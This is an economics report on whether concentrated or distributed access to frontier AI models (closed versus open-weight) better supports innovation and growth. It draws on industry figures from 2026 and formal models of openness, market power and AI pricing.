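# Concentrated or widely distributed access to advanced AI: effects on innovation and economic growth

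## What can be concentrated, and why it matters for growth

Advanced AI models write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable at a given time, takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few firms do it. These firms, the *developers*, decide who else may use their models. Some sell access to a model but keep it on machines that they or a licensed host control (a *closed model*). Others publish the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it (an *open-weight model*).

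Access is *concentrated* when a few firms control the most capable models and decide who may use them, for what purposes and at what price. It is *distributed* when many firms and individuals can use, adapt or run highly capable models without one supplier's continuing permission. People disagree about which arrangement produces more innovation and faster growth, partly because "access" can mean owning chips, owning model weights, having permission to use a model, being able to adapt it, or having a claim on its profits.

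### Five things that "access" covers

Ownership of AI chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing and capabilities, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI was still probably the largest user among developers, with capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents out capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. A good deal of the world's AI computing power goes to none of the leading developers, although Epoch AI thinks the developers' share may grow much larger within a few years.

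Whoever holds a model's weights can run it, copy it, alter it or switch it off. People who only have permission to use the model can't do any of these things on their own authority. OpenAI serves around one billion people, who don't need copies of its closed models to use them. Use can therefore spread widely while one company keeps control. Access to such a model looks widely distributed when measured by the number of users, but concentrated when measured by the number of weight holders.

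Paying to use a model does not always include the ability to adapt it. A company can pay for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model on sale in late 2026, and give it detailed instructions, but TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) as unsupported. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo allows fine-tuning, and customers can download the weights, run them on their own machines and customise them, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. The right to adapt Ergo is still more useful to some customers than to others. TrustList's *Ergo* reports that the files take up between 626 gigabytes and 2.22 terabytes and that Amazon wrote the licence itself. Amazon also tuned the model for its own chips, and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases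 Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) said it was unclear how easily other firms could run it at first.

Cloud companies can earn a large part of a model's revenue without having trained it. They sell the use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, and the two developers have split the proceeds with them differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all of this revenue as its own, pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a further share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and paid for none of the computing.

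### Four ways to release a model

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to selected partners, sell it to anyone who pays, or publish the weights. OpenAI's Astra models went through the first three stages in about three months. The company paused GPT-6 Astra roughly a month before its September 2026 release, after the model triggered safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). It then offered the model to a limited set of cybersecurity and enterprise customers (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on November 17 to paying subscribers and to any programmer paying by the token, which is a word or piece of a word (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

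Makers of open-weight models also release them in stages. The Chinese firm Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale in late October 2026 and promised in its announcement to publish the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it published them. The Paris company Mistral previewed its Large 4 model for about three weeks before publishing the weights.

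The arrangements differ most in whether the developer can later revoke access. It can withdraw a model from partners or customers within hours. If it has published the weights, it can decline to publish the next set but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who held which models in late 2026

Three American firms led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). All three models are closed.

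The strongest open-weight models came from a wider range of places. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, or weights. Mistral trained the 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 from scratch in about two months, using 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, on December 1.

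*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put two open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, 93 and 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) had found an average lag of about four months in the first part of the year. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates a lag of six to seven months in hacking and defending software. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that one outside index even placed Kimi K3.1 Pro above GPT-6 Astra.

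These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the gap depends heavily on the task. A comparison that Amazon (2026) published when it launched Ergo shows this. The scores below are the percentages of tasks each model completed on the first attempt.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Ultra Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
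| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 3.1 | 7.5 |

A firm would lose nothing on the coding test by choosing Kimi, but Kimi does about half as well as Fable 5.2 on scientific work and less than a fifth as well on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks. Amazon's numbers for rivals deserve some caution because it has a product to sell. On another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it measured Mistral Large 4 at 30%, while Mistral reports 41%. But on the long-task test, Amazon's own model scored far behind the closed ones, a result Amazon would have no marketing reason to invent.

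These comparisons cover only released models. In December 2026 the leading developers were testing stronger models that they had not released, so the best downloadable model trails the best model in existence by more than Raschka's 93 days, though outsiders can't say how much more.

### Costly to train, free to copy, costly to run

Economists call a good *non-rival* when one person's use leaves no less of it for anyone else. A recipe is non-rival, unlike a loaf of bread. Model weights are also non-rival. Training them is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing, and a thousand firms can use the same weights at once.

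Running a model with published weights still takes chips, and a chip can't serve two users at the same moment. Even the compressed version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's costly B200 or B300 chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). More downloads don't add to the world's supply of chips. Once the weights are published, users no longer need the developer's permission, but they still need to own a data centre or rent capacity in one.

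This cost structure favours a small number of sellers, because a developer's training cost per customer falls as it gains customers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) finds significant economies of scale and fierce competition among the leading firms, and warns that the market could "tip" towards a few of them.

It also makes prices hard to judge. A *markup* is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $1 billion on training, then sells each batch of answers for $20 after spending $5 on computing, a markup of 4. If it sells 100 million batches, it collects $1.5 billion more than it spends on computing for them.

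*Rent* is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Once the model exists, the training money can't be recovered, and the developer would keep running the model at any price above $5, so a customer can fairly call the whole $1.5 billion rent. An investor deciding whether to pay for the next model will answer that no model would have been built without the first $1 billion plus a normal return, so only the remainder is rent. Both are right, but the customer is asking what it takes to keep an existing model running, and the investor is asking what it takes to get one built. Many disputes over AI prices are about which of these questions matters more.

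### Output, growth and the road from laboratory to market

AI matters for growth beyond its own industry because it looks like a *general-purpose technology*, one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. Electricity is the usual example. Factories gained from it by installing motors on individual machines and then rearranging the floor around them. These motors and layouts were *complementary inventions*, the new products, processes and ways of organising work that make a general-purpose technology useful in a particular place. They also raised demand for electricity, which increased the reward for improving it. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, accepts that AI has this breadth but objects that the label can hide who controls the underlying infrastructure and who collects the rents.

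The way access to AI is arranged can change the *level* of output or its *growth rate*. In an economy that grows 2% a year, cheaper AI might raise output by 10% once, with growth then continuing at 2%. Or a steady flow of new inventions might raise growth to 2.5% with no initial jump. The economy with the one-off gain would be larger for almost twenty years. After fifty, the faster-growing economy would be about 16% larger, and its lead would keep widening. Measured growth rises in both cases while firms are still adopting the cheaper technology, so a few years of high growth are not enough to tell which kind of gain has occurred.

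Invention and adoption should also be considered separately, since an arrangement that helps one may hurt the other. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, a survey of recent research, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe the economist Ben Jones's work on why brilliant machines might not bring rapid progress. Physical experiments, regulatory approval and getting people to change would still take time. They add, from work by Athey and Morton, that market power can also be a bottleneck, because a high price keeps a finished invention out of use. We also can't establish how much the economy has gained from a developer's accounts alone, since, as Moggi points out, high revenue per employee may reflect the power to charge more rather than higher output.

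### The case for each side

Supporters of concentration argue that companies won't invest enough in advanced AI without the prospect of large profits. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Supporters also argue that coordination reduces waste. When ten firms train similar models, they use chips and talent to produce what one firm could have trained and copied for the rest. A firm that develops its model, software and serving systems together can also get more out of each chip, an advantage that Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, attributes to the best closed developers. Finally, supporters argue that someone needs to control access to dangerous abilities. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working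 attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model can refuse such requests and cut off the customer, and preventing disasters leaves more resources for investment.

Supporters of wide distribution argue first that it lowers prices. If many companies can host the same weights, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing, and firms that could not afford AI start to use it. More users also means more experiments. No developer knows which uses will work in a shipyard, a law office or a seed laboratory, and people who work there can try ideas that a distant supplier would never prioritise. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Chatterji, Rock and Talamás suggesting that large corporations lose some of their advantage in attracting talent once any start-up can use expert-level AI. A firm with its own copy of a model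 also does not have to worry that its supplier will raise the price, change the terms or cut off access if the two become rivals.

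## Paying for frontier models: does innovation need market power?

The argument that developers need large profits starts from their costs. Korinek and Vipra divide these into three parts: a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to fine-tune it for each area of use, and a small cost to produce each answer. Developers have economies of scale because they can spread the fixed costs over many customers. They also have *economies of scope*, because one model can correct prose, plan a holiday and find errors in code, so they don't have to train a new one for each market.

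### Rising costs and scarce inputs

Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. If that pace continued, a frontier model would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026, not counting the trial runs before the final one. A model some way behind the frontier costs far less. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips in about two months, which would cost roughly $23 million at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour.

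Skilled people and data are scarce too. Researchers prefer to work where they can use the most chips and alongside other leading researchers, so a newcomer usually has to pay extra to hire from the leaders. Companies that own search engines, video sites or social networks have data that others can't collect. Data from the open web is also getting harder to collect, and by 2024 about 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-gathering software. Developers can make up for part of this shortage by having models generate training data, but that takes more computing, so the firms that can already afford it benefit most.

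### How the market could tip

In the early 2000s, many companies entered each new digital platform market and lost money for years, until most gave up and the one or few that remained began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra ask whether AI could go the same way. Economies of scale and customers' reluctance to switch make this more likely, as they did with platforms. Other forces are weaker. One ChatGPT user gains little from another, whereas a social network becomes more useful when a friend joins. User data helps improve a model but is not the main source of better quality. AI that speeds up AI research could also let a leader extend its lead, a possibility discussed later under general capability.

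The number of firms that can survive depends on how fast training costs grow relative to sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers together earn $60 billion a year after paying to run their models, and that each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Six equal firms can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while those earnings double, only four can. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or sales will grow faster. They suggest that rising costs were already a reason for some exits, such as Inflection AI's. Its founders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft in March 2024 under a $650 million licensing deal.

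Yet the same two economists found fierce competition. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked developer's only 57.7% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI often released an update soon after a rival took the top position, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

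### Three leaders and very large bills

By late 2026, no single firm had come to dominate the market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within eight points of one another at the top of Epoch AI's index. Moonshot AI was about three months behind, and Amazon, Meta, Mistral and SpaceX also trained large models.

OpenAI meanwhile lost its lead in sales. At the end of 2023, its models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, counting the products that Microsoft built on them. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's was $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. The two companies have not always counted sales through cloud providers the same way, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, OpenAI moved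 first and lost a large lead in under three years, so it did not have a secure monopoly.

Competition on this scale is expensive. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, when it lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%, while a headline carried by 24/7 Wall St. (2026) gives an operating loss of $567 million, so whether Anthropic made a profit depends on which costs are counted. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026).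 Some of that spending went to serving customers, so computing for training cost less than the total.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Of that total, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, which is more than the $81 billion Anthropic would take in annually at its October sales rate.

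Investors who pay for this must expect high margins later, or at least much larger sales. So the fact that three developers are competing hard and spending heavily may not show that innovation can do without market power. Korinek and Vipra point out that companies rushed into the platform markets because each hoped to be the only one left. If AI investors are making the same bet, they are funding today's competition in the hope of market power later.

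### Monopoly, rivalry and the reward for inventing

Economists have argued for more than eighty years about whether innovation needs market power. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), held that large firms with some market power drive technical progress. Their profits pay for research, and some protection from imitators makes the research worth doing. He also thought a monopoly rarely lasts, because another firm's new product eventually destroys it. On this view, high AI prices reward developers for the last model and fund the next one.

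Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm, because profit from the new product partly replaces profit the monopolist already earns on the old one. Economists now call this the *replacement effect*.

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied that Arrow had assumed the monopolist faced no threat of entry. Suppose an outsider will enter the market unless the monopolist gets the invention first. A monopoly usually earns more than two competing firms earn together, so keeping the outsider out is worth more to the monopolist than entering is worth to the outsider, and the monopolist will outbid it.

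A small numerical example illustrates all three arguments. Demand for a standard piece of AI work is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs 60 to produce, and an invention cuts that to 40.

| Who gets the invention | Price without it | Price with it | Profit without it | Profit with it | Value of the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monopolist that nobody threatens | 80 | 70 | 400 | 900 | 500 |
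| An inventor in a competitive industry | 60 | just under 60 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| A monopolist that an entrant would otherwise displace | just under 60 | 70 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Everyone, at a price equal to cost | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The secure monopolist sells 20 units at a margin of 20 before the invention and 30 units at a margin of 30 afterwards. The inventor in a competitive industry would also like to charge 70, but its rivals can still sell at 60, so it charges just under 60 and sells 40 units at a margin of nearly 20. In the third row, the entrant would take the whole market in the same way if it got the invention, leaving the old monopolist with nothing. The last row counts the benefit to buyers. They save 20 on each of the 40 units they already bought, or 800, and they buy 20 more units worth on average 10 more than they cost to make, which adds 200.

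A secure monopolist that would gain only 500 from an innovation won't do the research if it costs 600, although an inventor facing competition would. This is a reason not to give one AI developer a secure monopoly. Schumpeter's argument supports letting a successful innovator profit for a period, which doesn't require permanent control of the market.

An AI developer in a competitive market can earn the 800 only if others can't copy its improvement immediately. If they can, the price drops to 40 and the developer earns nothing. So the developer needs exclusive use of its improvement for a while, and it can have that in a market with several strong rivals.

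The 900 implies that a leading developer will spend most when it fears losing its lead. But its customers do better if the entrant secures the invention, because they then pay just under 60 instead of 70. A leader may therefore reserve chips or hire a smaller rival's staff mainly to keep others out, even when the others would have used them equally well.

Gilbert and Newbery's reply works best when everyone knows what the invention is and the highest bidder gets it. Jennifer Reinganum showed in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that when nobody knows who will succeed or when, an incumbent may invest less than a challenger in an invention big enough to take over the market. AI looks more like her case. Sixteen developers passed GPT-4 in under two years, and OpenAI could not have stopped them by buying any single patent or rival.

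Some worthwhile research will not happen under any of these arrangements. Research that costs 950 would leave society 50 better off, but no firm in the table would pay for it. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the 1,000 leaves out the complementary inventions that other firms might build on the cheaper product. Buyers get the full 1,000 only at a price of 40, which gives the inventor nothing towards the research. Market power is not the only way to fund research, because governments can pay some of the cost through grants, prizes or purchases.

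Philippe Aghion and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). In their model, firms of nearly equal ability innovate to get ahead of one another, and tougher competition makes getting ahead more valuable. But tougher competition discourages firms that have fallen behind, because they expect to earn little even if they catch up. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and later falls. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the profit margins and patents of listed British firms from 1973 to 1994. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis for American manufacturers in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

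The leading AI developers behave like the evenly matched firms in the economic model. Their benchmark scores are close, and they respond quickly to each other's releases. This is some evidence that a merger among them would slow progress. It is weaker evidence of how much competition would be too much, partly because patents are a poor measure of innovation in an industry that keeps many of its methods secret.

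### Copying and the time left to earn the money back

The inventor earns its 800 only until a competitor catches up. If the 800 is a yearly profit and the research cost 1,000, the inventor needs fifteen months alone in the market to recover its money. If a competitor matches it after four months, the inventor will have earned only about 267. Buyers pay less from then on, but the inventor may decide not to fund the next invention.

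One way to catch up is *distillation*, in which the follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower still needs chips and a decent model to start with, but it avoids some of the costly trial and error that produced the stronger model's abilities.

There is good evidence that the technique works. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large model, R1. One of them scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A starting model of the same size, trained by trial and error without those examples, scored 47%. However, DeepSeek owned R1, and a rival would have less access to it.

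Copying worked less well in an earlier test. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers. People at first rated the models' answers highly because they imitated ChatGPT's confident style. But on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

Establishing how much distillation has contributed to the progress of actual rivals is much harder. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's own figures, and even if exact, they don't measure how much the copied answers improved the other firms' models. Followers also read published research, hire experienced staff and benefit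 from cheaper chips. An open-weight model could have come within three or four months of the frontier by any of these routes.

The lead also lasts longer on some tasks than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with the closed models on Amazon's coding test but not on scientific work or very long tasks, so a developer can lose its advantage in one market and keep it in another. Customers seem to notice small differences in quality. Mowshowitz attributes a slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with others. Even so, Anthropic's revenue was more than twelve times its level a year earlier. Followers may have reduced what the leaders earn, but so far the leaders still sell a great deal and plan to spend more.

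### Why some developers give weights away

Even if developers generally need a period of exclusive control over their inventions, some publish their models' weights. Many of these firms make their money elsewhere. Meta made its money from advertising, so releasing its Llama models for free did not undercut its main business. Korinek and Vipra add that Meta started late, with a first Llama model clearly below the frontier, and that giving it away was the only way to become relevant in the market. Meta's licence still excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept other large social networks from benefiting.

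Other developers sell something that becomes more valuable when the model is free. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud service. Amazon, which sells cloud computing, tuned Ergo for its own chips. A free model can also hurt a rival that depends on selling access, because customers won't pay much for a closed model that is only slightly better. The firm that publishes the weights loses little if it never planned to sell access.

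These motives fade as a developer approaches the frontier. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer that can leave some of the work of improving its model to outside specialists. A developer with a weak model often gains from being partly open, because the specialists make the product good enough to sell, but one with a strong model can charge for access straight away and prefers to stay closed. Meta has moved in the predicted direction, introducing Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. OpenAI has released open-weight models called gpt-oss alongside its closed flagships.

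A developer may also hope to learn from the people who use its weights. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure how much this matters by counting how many outside developers built on each of 95 open-weight models through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The models came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. Having a hundred more outside developers was associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Greater openness attracted more outside developers to weak models, but this effect shrank as quality rose and, by their equation, turned negative above a quality of about 0.43. The best model in the data scored 0.575.

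From this, Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its cost to the developer. Only Alibaba's Qwen showed a clear short-term gain. They conclude that the other firms were mainly investing in better future models. The estimate is fragile because nobody can observe what openness costs a developer. They calculated the cost by assuming that each firm had chosen the most profitable degree of openness. If a firm published weights to weaken a rival or to please its government, they could have counted that motive as expected future profit.

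### A model of how open to be

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out when openness is profitable and what happens if a government requires it. In the first of their model's two periods, a single developer sets a fee, *w*, and a degree of openness, η, which covers weights, documentation and anything else that makes a model easier to adapt. A downstream firm then decides how much effort, *Q*, to put into adapting the model to its own product. This effort costs *cQ*²/(1 + η), where *c* is a constant, so greater openness makes it cheaper. If the firm earns θ for each unit of use, its most profitable effort is *Q* = (1 + η)(θ − *w*)/(2*c*), which rises when the fee falls or openness increases.

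A rival model arrives in the second period, and the downstream firm can stay or switch. What the firm has learned that is useful only with the first model, measured by *k*, lowers the cost of staying by a factor of 1 + *kQ*. Some of the tools and methods that the first developer made public also work with the rival's model, which lowers the cost of switching by a factor of 1 + η. If both developers charge the same fee in that period, the firm stays when *kQ* is at least as large as η. Openness can therefore help the first developer by encouraging use and learning, or harm it by making it easier for the firm to leave.

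The developer has three sensible strategies. It can *harvest* by charging a high fee with full openness and accepting that the customer will leave. It can *defend* by keeping the fee high but limiting openness so that the customer stays. Or it can *dominate* by charging a low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even though the model is fairly open. The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's sets of illustrative values (θ = 5, *c* = 1, a fee of either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness of at most 1.5).

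| Learning, *k* | Strategy | First fee | Openness | Effort, period 1 | Effort, period 2 | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | Same developer |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | Same developer |
| 0.26, full openness required | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Rival |

As learning becomes more important, openness first falls and then rises. When customers learn little, the developer stays open, because keeping them would require it to be much less open and would lose it more revenue now than their later fees would bring in. When they learn somewhat more, keeping them is worth the lost revenue, so the developer restricts openness. When they learn a great deal, it can be open again and still keep them.

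The last two rows show what Xu and colleagues call the *openness trap*. A rule requiring full openness raises η only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.50, but the developer can no longer keep its customer, so it stops charging a low fee to win loyalty. Effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises too little in the second to make up for it, and total welfare (all firms' profits plus users' gains) falls by about 3%. If the developer was defending, the same rule raises welfare, because the fee was already high and customers gain from the extra openness.

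With these values, the trap can occur only if *k* is above about 0.257, and the model covers only values below 0.267. The trap therefore occupies a very small part of the range. It can disappear if what a firm learns from one model also helps it use another. The harvest strategy also requires the developer to charge a high fee for hosting a fully open model, but once the weights are public, other cloud companies can host the same model and undercut the developer.

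Xu and colleagues hold the quality of both models fixed and leave out the cost of training them, so their result applies to adapting existing models. A rule that makes adaptation cheaper could still reduce what a developer expects to earn from its next model. The size of the loss would depend on how long the developer can stay ahead and whether it also sells hosting, chips or advertising.

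## What developers charge and who keeps the gains

When AI developers charge more, their customers have to raise their own prices, use less AI or accept smaller profits, and some planned firms never open. An economy's gain from AI therefore depends on the price of access as well as on what the models can do. Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) analyzes an extreme case in which a single foreign supplier sells AI to a whole country.

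### A country that buys its AI from one foreign supplier

The country has two sectors, and both sell only to domestic households. One provides services such as teaching and care, using skilled and unskilled workers but no AI. In the other, each firm sells its own variety of product and can use AI to replace all of its unskilled workers. Households spend a fixed share of their income, α, on products from this second sector.

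A firm that adopts AI pays the supplier a *usage fee* on each unit it produces and a fixed *access fee*, φ. It also pays a domestic fixed cost, *F*, which Athey and Scott Morton treat as a licence fee returned to households.

The usage fee makes each unit more expensive to produce, and firms raise their prices to match. The access fee leaves the cost of one more unit unchanged, but each firm needs more sales to break even, so the sector has room for fewer firms. Their number is

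*N* = α*Y* / (σ(*F* + φ))

where *Y* is national income and σ measures how readily customers switch from one product to another. When σ is 4, firms charge 4/3 of their unit cost, which leaves a quarter of their sales to cover fixed costs. Suppose national income is 800 and households spend 30% of it, or 240, in this sector. A quarter of that is 60, so the sector supports 60 firms if each has a fixed cost of 1. An access fee of 1 doubles the fixed cost and leaves room for 30.

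Athey and Scott Morton then compare the country's welfare, meaning its real income, with AI and without it. They multiply three ratios:

*W*(AI) / *W*(0) = (*m*(0) / *m*(AI))^α × (*F* / (*F* + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × *Y*(AI) / *Y*(0)

Here *m* is the cost of producing one unit. Cheap AI raises welfare by lowering this cost. The ratio containing φ measures what households lose when they have fewer products to choose from. National income falls when fees go abroad. It also depends on how much displaced workers can earn in teaching and care, where their arrival pushes wages down.

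If α is 0.3, σ is 4 and the access fee equals the existing fixed cost, the variety ratio is one half to the power of 0.1, or 0.933. Lost variety then lowers welfare by about 7%, before any change in unit costs or income. AI would have to cut unit costs by about 21% to offset this. The loss is larger when the products are less alike, at about 19% if σ is 2 and 3% if σ is 8.

### How much the supplier can charge

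A firm will adopt AI only if doing so earns it at least as much as keeping its old method while its rivals use AI. Suppose a unit costs 10 to produce with the old method, and 4 in skilled labour plus the usage fee with AI. The table applies Athey and Scott Morton's adoption condition to these invented numbers. It uses σ = 4 and ignores changes in wages and national income.

| Usage fee | Unit cost with AI | Highest access fee firms accept | Firms, compared with no AI | Supplier's share of the sector's sales |
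|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | none | 100% | 45% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.95 × *F* | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.6 × *F* | 22% | 45% |
| 0 | 4 | 14.6 × *F* | 6% | 23% |

All of these combinations are at the limit of adoption, where firms would go back to the old method if the supplier charged any more. A monopolist usually wants to be at this limit because households spend a fixed share of their income in the sector whatever its prices are. Raising the usage fee from 2 to 6 lifts AI's share of unit costs from a third to 60%, while the sector's total sales stay the same. The main restraint is that high fees reduce national income, and so reduce what households can spend. Athey and Scott Morton find that this sometimes leads the supplier to charge less than the limit.

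With these numbers, the supplier does best with a usage fee of about 4. If the government caps that fee at 2, the supplier can raise the access fee to 3.6 times *F* and still take 45% of the sector's sales. The number of firms then falls from about half its original level to less than a quarter. If the government bans access fees instead, the supplier raises the usage fee to 6 and again takes 45%. Neither policy helps households in this example, because the benefit of any lower prices is cancelled out by having fewer products to choose from. To leave some of the savings with households, the government has to limit both fees.

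The highest usage fee a supplier can charge falls as AI spreads. Displaced workers accept lower wages elsewhere, which makes the old method cheaper for any firm that goes back to it. If the old method's cost drops from 10 to 9, the highest possible fee drops from 6 to 5. The supplier therefore has to leave firms a little more of the gains than it would if only one firm adopted AI.

### Why displaced workers can lose twice

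In standard economic models, making a machine more expensive helps the workers it replaces, because firms hire some of them back. Athey and Scott Morton assume that a firm either adopts AI completely or doesn't adopt it, so a small rise in the fee for AI leads firms to raise their prices but not to rehire workers.

Suppose a displaced worker's wage falls by 10% while cheap AI lowers the cost of living by 5%. The worker can buy about 5% less than before. If the AI supplier then raises its fees until the cost of living returns to its original level, the worker can buy 10% less and has still lost the old job. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". Some workers may escape it. When AI fees rise, skilled workers leave the AI-using sector for teaching and care. If those services need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, demand for unskilled workers rises too.

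### When the profits stay at home

The assumption of foreign ownership is realistic for most countries, since the leading developers are American, but it fits the United States much less well. When a domestic developer earns the fees, they remain part of national income, passing from customers to shareholders and employees. The country still suffers from higher prices and from the firms that never opened. If the profits spread widely, they also raise spending on services such as care, making those services more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that their model may still be a fair approximation where the profits stay in the country but reach few people.

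A second supplier would matter even more. If a rival sells an equally good model for 1 per unit, nobody will pay a usage fee of 6. The rival's price, rather than the cost of the old workforce, then limits what a developer can charge. Partial adoption would weaken the double harm, because some firms would respond to a higher fee by giving tasks back to people.

Athey and Scott Morton also leave out the cost of developing AI, though they acknowledge that tight limits on profits might discourage development. They compare levels of output, so they don't estimate a growth rate. Their result still matters for growth if the missing firms would have made complementary inventions, but the variety ratio measures only the value households would have gotten from those firms' products.

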